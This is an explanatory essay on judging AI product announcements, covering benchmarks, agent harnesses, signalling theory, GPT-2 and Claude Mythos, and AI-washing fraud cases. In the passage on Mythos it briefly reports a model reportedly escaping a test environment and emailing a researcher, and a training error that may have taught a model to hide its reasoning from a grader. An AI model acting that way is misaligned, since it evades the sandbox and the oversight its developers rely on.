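# Is AI a marketing stunt? Telling real capability from hype in AI product announcements

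## The accusation, and the parts of an AI product

In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, called the excitement over Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Curl is a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Anthropic had announced in April that the model was too good at finding security flaws in software for a public release, and had given it first to a small group of organizations so that they could fix their worst flaws. Stenberg received a report of the model's findings in curl's source code, and the report yielded one confirmed flaw of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

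Sceptics often call AI announcements marketing, and the announcements are frequent. Anthropic alone launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, each with new capability claims. A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a stated kind of task at a stated rate, cost and level of human help. The accusation ranges from faking a result to exaggerating a real one. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Behold Mythos!*, in June 2026, that some observers saw even Anthropic's emphasis on danger as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology.

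Stenberg's own charge was narrower than the phrase "marketing stunt" suggests. He complained that Mythos seemed little better than the AI tools his project already used, and he said he could speak only for curl. In the same post, he wrote that AI-powered analysers find security flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser did, and that all modern models are good at this.

### What an announcement contains

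The company writes the launch post, chooses everything in it and publishes it on its own website on the day of release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with results from the company's testing before release, including that the models had solved two open problems in black hole physics and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

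Most launches also come with a benchmark table. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's results on 14 benchmarks, beside those of two other Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Outside groups wrote many of these tests, but Anthropic chose which ones to print. Fable 5.2 doesn't lead on every benchmark, since Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. But half the cells in Gemini's column are empty, and according to a footnote, each lab's scores on one of the cybersecurity benchmarks come from different tasks. TechSpot cautioned that the equivalent scores for Fable 5.1 were Anthropic's own and not independent proof that the model beat every competitor.

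A demonstration shows the system doing one thing, often on video. The company picks the task, runs it and decides what to show. For Fable 5, Anthropic published a time-lapse of the model playing the video game Pokémon FireRed from start to finish using only raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools.

Customer quotations are the customers' words, but the company chooses which to print, and Anthropic introduced the ones for Fable 5 as "a selection". In the same post, Anthropic passed on a report from Stripe, the payments company, that Fable 5 had carried out a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, when a whole team would have needed more than two months by hand. This capability claim may well be true, but it is incomplete, because Anthropic didn't say how much the day's work cost, how many hours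 Stripe's engineers put in, or how the two-month figure was estimated.

Customers can have a stake in the products they praise. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story from July, Silas Alberti of Cognition says Fable 5 is the first Claude model he would trust to leave running overnight. Cognition makes Devin, an AI software engineer, and tests Claude models inside it. It also wrote FrontierCode, the coding benchmark at the top of the Fable 5.2 table. This doesn't make the praise false, but a testimonial and a benchmark from the same firm are weaker evidence than they would be from two unconnected firms.

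The system card is a long technical document describing how the company tested the model's abilities and safety. Company staff write it, sometimes with results from outsiders. The card for the November release, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has sections on testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Companies also amend these cards after launch. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the part on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) to clarify which tests it had built after training and to say more about their limitations.

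Executives and publicity staff supply the forecasts and the slogans. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026), though there is no agreed test for AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The launch also included plenty of claims that could be checked. For example, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. But the AGI claim got most of the attention, as The Next Web (2026) observed.

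Launch-day news coverage mostly repeats all this. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) called the results "nothing short of impressive" less than an hour after Anthropic's announcement, too soon for a reporter to have rerun the tests.

The package usually lacks an independent evaluation, which is a test designed, run and published by someone who doesn't stand to gain if people believe the claim. No independent evaluation of Mythos 5 was available when The Batch covered it in June. Outside evaluators can also depend on the company's consent. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other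 developers.

### One bug, fixed by an agent

Announcements tend to credit "the model" with whatever the whole product did. The model is the trained neural network. It only turns input text or images into output, so it cannot open a file, run a program or recall an earlier conversation on its own. The harness, which many sources call the "scaffold", is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory, retries and a stopping rule. An agent is a model running in a harness, which lets it act over many steps. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples of harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the simplest harness as a loop: receive a prompt, call the model, execute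 an action, observe the result, repeat.

In an invented example, an invoicing program gives customers one month to pay, and a user complains that invoices dated 31 January fall due on 31 February. The user pastes the complaint into a coding agent, which makes six calls to the model.

| Call | What the model outputs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to read the file that computes due dates | Before the call, sends the complaint, its standing instructions and a list of tools; afterwards, reads the file and adds its text to the record |
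| 2 | An edit that makes such invoices fall due on 28 February | Writes the edit into the file |
| 3 | A request to run the program's tests | Runs them and adds the result to the record: one test fails, because February 2028 has 29 days |
| 4 | A second edit, which looks up the length of the month in the given year | Writes the edit into the file |
| 5 | A request to run the tests again | Runs them and adds the result to the record: all pass |
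| 6 | A message that the bug is fixed | Applies its stopping rule, ends the run and shows the user the changes |

The model produced the diagnosis, both edits and the reading of the failed test. The harness carried out every action on the computer and allowed the model a second attempt. Without a tool for running tests, or with a rule that ended the run after one edit, the same model would have returned a program that gets leap years wrong. Developers train models together with particular harnesses, so the boundary is a little blurred in practice. Even so, Gertler and colleagues report that the choice of harness can change the same model's score several-fold.

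Cost enters through tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write and by which companies charge. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a simple harness sends the whole record again each time. Suppose the record starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with every call, and the model writes 500 tokens per call. Over six calls it reads 60,000 tokens and writes 3,000. At Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out, the repair costs 60 cents. (The real bill would be lower, since text that the system has stored from an earlier call costs much less to read again.)

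A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write on a task. In the example, the first three calls use 22,500 tokens and the fourth needs another 11,500. A budget of 25,000 would end the run with the test still failing, and an evaluator would record a failure for a model that could have fixed the bug.

In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranks the model, run at its highest effort setting, first of 74 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. The model generated 275 million tokens during the evaluation, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. It cost $26.54 per task, which placed it last of 73 on cost. A buyer who reads only the Intelligence Index ranking will have a poor idea of what the same money would get from a cheaper model.

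To turn the invoice bug into a benchmark, an evaluator would collect a few hundred similar bugs, write tests to check each repair, and measure the share that an agent fixes. That share means little without a baseline to compare it with, such as an earlier model, another tool, or people working without AI. On FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark, Anthropic reports 69.9% for Fable 5.2, which is 13.6 percentage points better than Fable 5.1 and 4.4 points better than GPT-6 Astra. An announcement could truthfully lead with either gap. The curl dispute also depends partly on the choice of baseline. Stenberg saw little gain in Mythos over other AI tools, but he rated the new generation of AI tools as a whole a clear advance over the analysers that came before AI.

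### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models available to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. When they run as agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released.

The "day or more" rests on a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then estimate how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. They call that length the model's time horizon. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. The task set had few very long tasks and the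 model could already do nearly all of the set, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But in January Cotra's median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, and by March that already looked much too low. Anthropic has released several more capable models since. METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show that progress is fast and getting harder to measure.

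Progress is uneven. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. At the research institute Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the institute's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two that lead Epoch's general index of capability.

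Because these systems are so capable and so uneven, it is more useful to check how far each claim in an announcement is true than to ask whether AI really does anything. A claim can be true, false or exaggerated, and a true one still needs an explanation. Stenberg, for example, never operated Mythos himself. Someone else with access ran it on curl, in a harness that sent out several subagents to read files in parallel, and passed him the report. His verdict was therefore on "this setup", which included the model, the harness, the budget and the person running it. The same two questions apply to his verdict and to Anthropic's original claim, namely whether it is true and, if so, what produced the result.

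## How evidence can tell a true claim from publicity

People who call an AI announcement marketing may mean any of four things. The bluntest charge is that the company fabricated the result. A milder one is that the result is real but the company selected or staged it, for example by showing the best of fifty attempts or leaving out the help its engineers gave. Other critics accept the result but say the company exaggerated how large or how new the ability is. And some think the company calls its product dangerous to advertise its power. These charges imply different results when outsiders test the system.

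| Charge | What outside tests should find if the charge is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | No such ability, even with the company's own set-up | Outsiders reproduce the result |
| Selected or staged | Success on the tasks the company showed, and a much lower rate on tasks that outsiders pick | A similar rate on fresh tasks, with every attempt counted and all human help disclosed |
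| Exaggerated | A real ability, with a smaller lead over earlier models and other tools | The lead survives when the rivals get the same budget and the same care |
| Danger as advertising | Nothing definite about ability, but less danger than the company described | Experts with no stake find the same danger, and the company gives up something valuable because of it |

Stenberg complained that the claims about Mythos were exaggerated. There are proven cases of fabrication, but evidence that a company exaggerated its results doesn't show that it made them up.

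The charge that warnings about a model's danger are marketing is mostly about motive, so testing the model's ability cannot settle it. Such warnings promote a strong model at least as well as a weak one, since customers who try the weak one will be disappointed. A warning can therefore be both marketing and true. An article that Low (2026) reposted takes this view of Anthropic. It calls Claude "the real deal" and compares it to the iPhone, which changed a great deal and which Apple also sold with great skill, while describing the refusal to release Mythos as clever marketing.

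### The argument from interest

On launch day sceptics seldom have evidence against the result itself, so they argue from the company's interests. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case with some force. Each major release represents billions of dollars already spent and perhaps billions more in future investment, and the post concludes that readers should treat the release and its documentation as advertising. Put as premises, the argument runs:

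1. The company gains if people believe the claim.
2. The company would make the same claim whether or not it was true.
3. So the company's word is no evidence that the claim is true.

The conclusion depends on the second premise, and the first is only a reason for accepting it. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the company would be equally likely to make the announcement whether the claim was true or false, the ratio is 1, and the announcement should not change a reader's confidence in the claim.

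That is far from showing that the claim is false. An announcement counts against a claim only if companies make such announcements more often when the claim is false than when it is true. The forum post concedes that advertising can be accurate. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, argues that readers should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until outsiders have verified it. But a reader who does this can still estimate how likely a claim is to be true from earlier models, rival companies' results and the general pace of progress, and for some claims that estimate will be high.

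As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a new model can do a certain task at a stated rate and cost. Suppose also that companies in this position would publish the announcement 60% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 gives 3.6 to 7, so the reader's estimate rises to about 34%.

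Now an independent laboratory runs a test that true claims pass 90% of the time and false ones 9%. A pass is therefore 10 times as likely if the claim is true, and it raises the odds to 36 to 7, a probability of about 84%. Without the announcement, the same result would have raised the probability from 30% to 81%, so the announcement added about three percentage points. A hundred news stories repeating the company's figures would add almost nothing, because they all have the same source.

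If the model fails the test, the ratio is 10% over 91%, or about 0.11, and the estimate drops from 34% to 5%. But a failure can be weak evidence even when a pass would be convincing. Suppose true claims pass a harder test half the time and false ones pass it 5% of the time. A pass still has a ratio of 10, but a failure has a ratio of 50/95, which only lowers the estimate from 34% to 21%. Many real tests of AI systems are like this, because a capable model may fail if the evaluator set too small a token budget, used a poor harness, or looked for flaws in a program from which other people had already removed most of them.

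### When a company's word counts for something

The second premise fails when other people can check the claim quickly and easily. Suppose the reader still starts at 30%, but exposure would be so quick and embarrassing that a company would make the false claim only 5% of the time, while still announcing a true one 60% of the time. The ratio is now 12, and the announcement alone raises the reader's confidence to 84%, the same level that the announcement and the independent test reached together in the earlier example. This applies when a company says its public model can read a certain file format, which any customer can test that afternoon, or when it publishes a proof in computer-checkable form. It doesn't apply when a company says it has reached AGI, because people haven't agreed on what would prove that claim wrong.

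Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) is about costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what a listener believes. In its example, Sally knows her own ability, but a firm called Rayco doesn't and has to give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. The paper calls this self-signaling, meaning that Sally wants Rayco to think she is able if and only if she is. If the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance, Sally wants it whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing when she says "my ability is high".

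The argument from interest assumes that every AI company is like this second Sally. A more realistic case, which Farrell and Rabin take from 1982 work by Crawford and Sobel, lies between the two. Here Sally wants Rayco to think she is somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she can't do. An AI company that depends on repeat customers has similar reasons not to exaggerate too much. Crawford and Sobel showed that talk can still carry information in such a case, if it is vague.

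Suppose the true improvement in a new model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company always wants the public to believe a figure 10 points too high. It can describe the model as "improved" or as a "breakthrough". In equilibrium, companies with a true figure below 30 use the first word and the rest use the second. The public reads "improved" as 15, the average of 0 to 30, and "breakthrough" as 65, the average of 30 to 100. A company at 20 wants the public to believe 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65, so it has no reason to lie. But "breakthrough" covers everything from 30 to 100, and the company has no credible way to be more exact. If companies wanted to overstate by 25 points or more, the public could learn nothing from either word.

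Kartik studied communication in which senders face some penalty for lying. He found that they almost always claim to be better than they would if the listener knew the truth, and that they cluster at the highest claims. For AI announcements, this makes exaggeration a more sensible default suspicion than fabrication. It also makes superlatives the least informative part of a launch post, because companies with quite different results will all use them.

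When a claim is easy to make whether or not it is true, an action may be more convincing, but only if it is harder for those whose claim is false. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. In his example education does nothing for productivity, but each unit of it costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, a less productive worker who meets it is left with 0.5, so he does better to skip education and take the wage of 1. A more productive worker who meets it is left with 1.25, so he gets the education. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups, so the employer can trust the diploma. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and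 the employer would learn nothing from the diploma, however expensive it was.

### GPT-2 and the history of alarming announcements

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but withheld the full version and released a model 8% of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave misuse as the reason, including fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It also disclosed that staff had chosen the sample texts by hand and that a good sample usually took a few tries.

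Critics still quote OpenAI as calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but the phrase doesn't appear in OpenAI's post about the model. It came from news coverage, such as a Wired headline about a text generator "Too Dangerous to Make Public". Mitchell, a computer scientist, called one such headline overwrought.

Critics immediately accused OpenAI of withholding its large GPT-2 model for publicity. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised the mostly hostile reaction among academic researchers, including the charge that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to generate media hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory that OpenAI knew reporters would write more about research presented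 as dangerous, and that the attention would raise the perceived value of its safety work. The best evidence for this theory was that OpenAI gave journalists early access under an embargo, while the researcher Matt Gardner, quoted in The Next Web, knew of no outside researcher who had seen the large model.

OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that they had not been confident GPT-2 would do more good than harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly approved of withholding it because they wanted the field to start working out what it should publish. Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, found it plausible that the staff were worried and likely that the company had orchestrated the coverage. His main objection was that GPT-2, though good work, was the sort of advance that any of dozens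 of laboratories might produce within a month or two, so withholding it would achieve little.

Later events settled some of these questions. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, several groups had reproduced the work in whole or in part. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own version under the title *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. The replications ruled out fabrication and supported Lipton on novelty.

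The danger GPT-2 posed is harder to judge. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics can fairly cite this, though for most of those nine months the public had only the smaller models. But the model released in August already produced text that people found nearly as credible as the full model's, rating it 6.72 out of 10 against 6.91 in a study by Cornell researchers. OpenAI's partners found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. The risk was real but modest, and OpenAI had described it more cautiously than the headlines did.

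In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sees a routine: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all signed the GPT-2 post and later left for Anthropic. The same people did make both decisions, but that is equally consistent with a habit of publicity and with a lasting worry about misuse.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about what its product can do and turns them into a horror story. Belshaw traces the word through the writer Cory Doctorow, who applied the idea to the claim that Facebook's advertising amounts to mind control. That claim alarms the public, but it also implies to advertisers that the product works. By October 2026 the word was being applied to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*,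 uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power, and complains that such talk draws attention away from everyday harms such as copyright theft and bias. Jones still accepts that part of the warning is true and that there is a serious risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

### Was withholding Mythos a costly signal?

AI companies often warn about their models but rarely withhold them. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos: The System Card* that Mythos was the first model since GPT-2 that its maker initially kept from the public altogether. Anthropic said it did this because of the model's "large increase in capabilities." If withholding Mythos hurt the company, that might be better evidence of real capability than another warning.

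Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thought Anthropic was giving up an enormous amount of revenue by holding back Mythos. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an episode recorded two days after the announcement, Wiblin (2026) noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months on the strength of its previous models. Mythos was a larger advance than the trend predicted. He reasoned that if usefulness kept rising with measured ability, a release would probably push revenue into the hundreds of billions, and that Anthropic had decided this was not worth the risk.

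*Against Credulous AI Hype* answers Wiblin that the model may not have been ready, and that Anthropic may have published the claims early to build excitement before its stock-market listing. The post also objects that AI companies subsidise usage heavily, in which case forgone revenue would overstate forgone profit. It dismisses the figure of hundreds of billions as marketing for investors. A commenter thought this unfair, since revenue had just tripled and one more tripling would bring it close to $100 billion. Low's article also replies to Wiblin, arguing that "nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding," so scarcity itself helps to sell a product.

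How much money Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos depends partly on whether it had spare computing capacity. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains that an AI company's chips cost far more than the electricity to run them, so the company has a strong reason to keep them all in use. If Anthropic's chips were already busy serving other models, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else, and withholding it gave up only the difference between what Mythos would have earned and what those other sales earned.

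The deeper problem with using the lost revenue as proof of ability is that it fails Spence's condition. A signal separates good types from bad when it costs the good ones less, but a delay costs a company more if its model is strong. If a strong model would earn $10 billion during the delay and a weak one $1 billion, the company with the weak model gives up a tenth as much by waiting. Wiblin's estimate of the cost also assumes that Mythos was as capable as Anthropic said, so a doubter cannot use it to test that claim.

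The lost revenue is better evidence that a company's warning is sincere. Once outside tests have shown that a model is strong, a company that privately thought it harmless would give up a lot of money by withholding it for publicity. Withholding it therefore suggests that the company believes the warning, unless the delay cost little for one of the reasons critics give.

A company that bluffs risks being exposed, while an honest one doesn't, and Spence's argument depends on that kind of difference. Anthropic gave Mythos to about a dozen large companies, which could see for themselves whether it worked. It also said it had found thousands of serious flaws and would withhold the details until they were fixed. When Wiblin spoke, about 1% had been fixed, so outsiders could not yet check the rest, but they could do so once the details came out. One commenter on the forum post argued that a false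 claim would make "a very weird marketing ploy", because people would find it out so quickly. The same commenter believed that Anthropic had published cryptographic commitments to its unpublished reports. Such a commitment is a short code computed from a document, which lets anyone confirm later that the document wasn't changed. A company with nothing to report would gain little from publishing one.

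Some embarrassing admissions are also informative. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had admitted to a training error that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In about 8% of one kind of training episode, the software that scored the model had access to its private reasoning, which may have taught the model to hide that reasoning. The admission made Anthropic look careless and its safety results less reliable, so a company interested only in publicity would have kept quiet. The story that Mythos had escaped from a test environment and emailed a researcher is weaker evidence of candour, since it makes the model sound powerful.

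In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Marcus took this as proof that the danger had been pretended, because the model was suddenly safe enough to sell. But Fable 5 came with automatic filters for biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI models, which send flagged requests to an older model, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had said in April that it would use what it learned from Mythos to design safeguards for later models. A sincere company and a cynical one might both have done this, so the release is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere. Releasing the model without safeguards while the flaws were still unfixed would have been strong evidence for Marcus's view. Internal documents could settle the motive either way.

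A good test of ability, raised by one participant in the forum discussion, is whether Mythos went significantly beyond what the best harnesses could already do with existing models for the same spending. If older, cheaper models matched it at equal cost, without hints about where to look, Anthropic's defenders would have to concede that the leap was exaggerated. Critics would have to drop the claim that the leap was mostly presentation if people outside Anthropic ran the comparison under those conditions and Mythos kept a large lead.

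A sceptic in the same discussion, who thought the harness mattered more than the model, proposed a different test. If many products for deep bug-finding appeared within a year, that would support the sceptic's view. The sceptic then withdrew the test in a correction, because such products could appear for many reasons and would be just as likely to appear if the models themselves had improved.

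## Demonstrations that were staged, and demonstrations that held up

### Human workers behind the product

Some companies have passed off human work as AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. After a user tapped "buy" once, the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the billing details and complete the purchase on the shop's website. Saniger told investors that AI did all this "without human intervention", except in certain edge cases. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly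 because of the claim. This account is based on prosecutors' allegations, not a court's findings.

A customer who tried Nate would have seen it work, because the purchases went through. Trying a product can expose an AI that does nothing, but it doesn't reveal whether software or people are doing the work. The proof was on an internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and described the data as a trade secret. Investors asked about automation before investing, and Saniger repeatedly assured them that the app was fully automated. They might have learned more by placing a few thousand orders in the same minute, since a call centre would have fallen behind much sooner than software. Gizmodo notes that The Information had reported the allegations in 2022, about three years before the charges.

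Nate did have some AI. Saniger had bought technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases consistently. In autumn 2021, as the holiday season approached, he had engineers build simple bots to help the human workers, though he had told people that Nate didn't use bots.

Presto Automation, a listed company, sold fast-food chains a system called Presto Voice for taking drive-through orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes how it worked in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto's software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. The first version of Presto's own technology, which went into restaurants in September 2022, could not process any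 orders without the worker. A later version, in trials from June 2023, still needed one for about 70% of orders. Yet between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto filed five registration statements claiming that the product eliminated human order taking.

Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, meaning the share of orders completed without help from the restaurant's staff. An order typed in from start to finish by one of Presto's overseas workers still counted as having no intervention. So the figure could be accurate and still give investors a completely false idea of what the AI could do. Some executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one objected that Presto was quoting investors a figure of over 95% when the AI was "doing NONE of the work". That August Presto was still saying in public that its system took over 95% of orders without any human intervention, as Gizmodo's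 *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* reported after the company's filings had revealed the 70% figure.

Presto had also misled investors earlier. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech technology owned by a supplier, Hi Auto, but Presto's filings called it "our technology". Hi Auto's system worked to some extent, though it also had human support. An outsider who tested one of those units would mostly have been evaluating Hi Auto's technology.

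### What the law requires of an AI claim

Lawyers call cases like these AI washing, which means crediting AI with something that has another cause. The SEC found that Presto had broken a section of the Securities Act that forbids raising money through untrue statements about important facts. The section also covers statements that mislead by leaving things out, so an accurate rate with an odd definition was no defence. The SEC also found that Presto lacked proper procedures for checking what it told investors. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and received an order to stop but no fine. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) attributes the lack of a fine to the company's poor finances and its cooperation.

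The law firm Gunderson Dettmer, in its client note *‘AI-Washing’*, tells public companies to expect the SEC to scrutinize their press releases, social media posts, investor presentations and marketing materials as well as their formal filings. Private companies can also face fraud charges over what they tell investors, as the Nate case shows. The Federal Trade Commission oversees advertising to consumers and expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

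These rules work best against specific statements. A regulator can find out whether people typed in the orders, but it would struggle to prove that a company had not reached "the AGI era". The law therefore deters AI companies from inventing results much more than from exaggerating them.

Hidden workers cannot explain what the leading public models do. In the Artificial Analysis evaluation, Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens, or roughly 200 million words. A typist working at 40 words a minute would need about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, just to copy them out. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model at that volume. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced striking results from unreleased models, but in both cases outsiders could check much of the output without access to the model.

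### The elliptic-curve seeds

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects a great deal of internet traffic, and much of it relies on a few standard curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve's equation contains a constant derived from a "seed", an arbitrary 20-byte number, using a hash function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and never said where it got them. Some people suspected that the agency knew of a secret weakness in a small fraction of curves and had tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

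The best available account was more innocent. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, recalled that the seeds came from hashing a joke phrase. He had forgotten the exact wording, but it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Three years ago Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for recovering the original inputs.

On October 16, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that Claude had found the answer, which involved no joke phrase. Someone at the NSA had started drand48, a standard random number generator, from the computer's clock. A program then took the generator's output 20 bytes at a time, tried each piece as a seed, and rejected those that didn't give a valid curve.

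Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* writing a separate program to test this. When the program starts the generator at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, one of the standard curves. Together, six starting times in 1997 and 1998 produce ten published seeds.

Coincidence can't explain these matches. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, and each of the ten seeds is among the first 7,026 candidates after its starting time, so there are about 440 billion combinations of starting time and position. But there are about 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> possible 20-byte numbers, so the chance that any of those combinations would produce a given seed by luck is about 3 in 10<sup>37</sup>. Anyone who can program can repeat the test without trusting Anthropic or Valsorda.

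A similar calculation makes a backdoor very implausible. If the NSA could have picked any second in those two years, and then any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion choices, or 30 bits of freedom. The most worrying technique that critics had described used 70 bits, about a trillion times as many choices. Nobody has explained how NIST chose which seeds to publish, a small puzzle given that the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid ones.

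Valsorda's program shows that the answer is right, but not how Claude found it. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase theory, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. Readers have to rely on Anthropic for how long the model took and how much help it had. A person with the right hunch could also have solved the problem, because trying the clock takes little work once somebody thinks of it. So the result is stronger evidence about the curves than about the model. Anthropic didn't overstate it, and told readers to take it as "a fun closing chapter" that required no action.

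### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. One 199-page paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros from only a thin, narrowing sliver of that region.

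About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If the code passes, the theorem it states is proved, whether the code was written by a mathematician, a model or a company with a motive to exaggerate. For the result on the zeta function, the Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the check.

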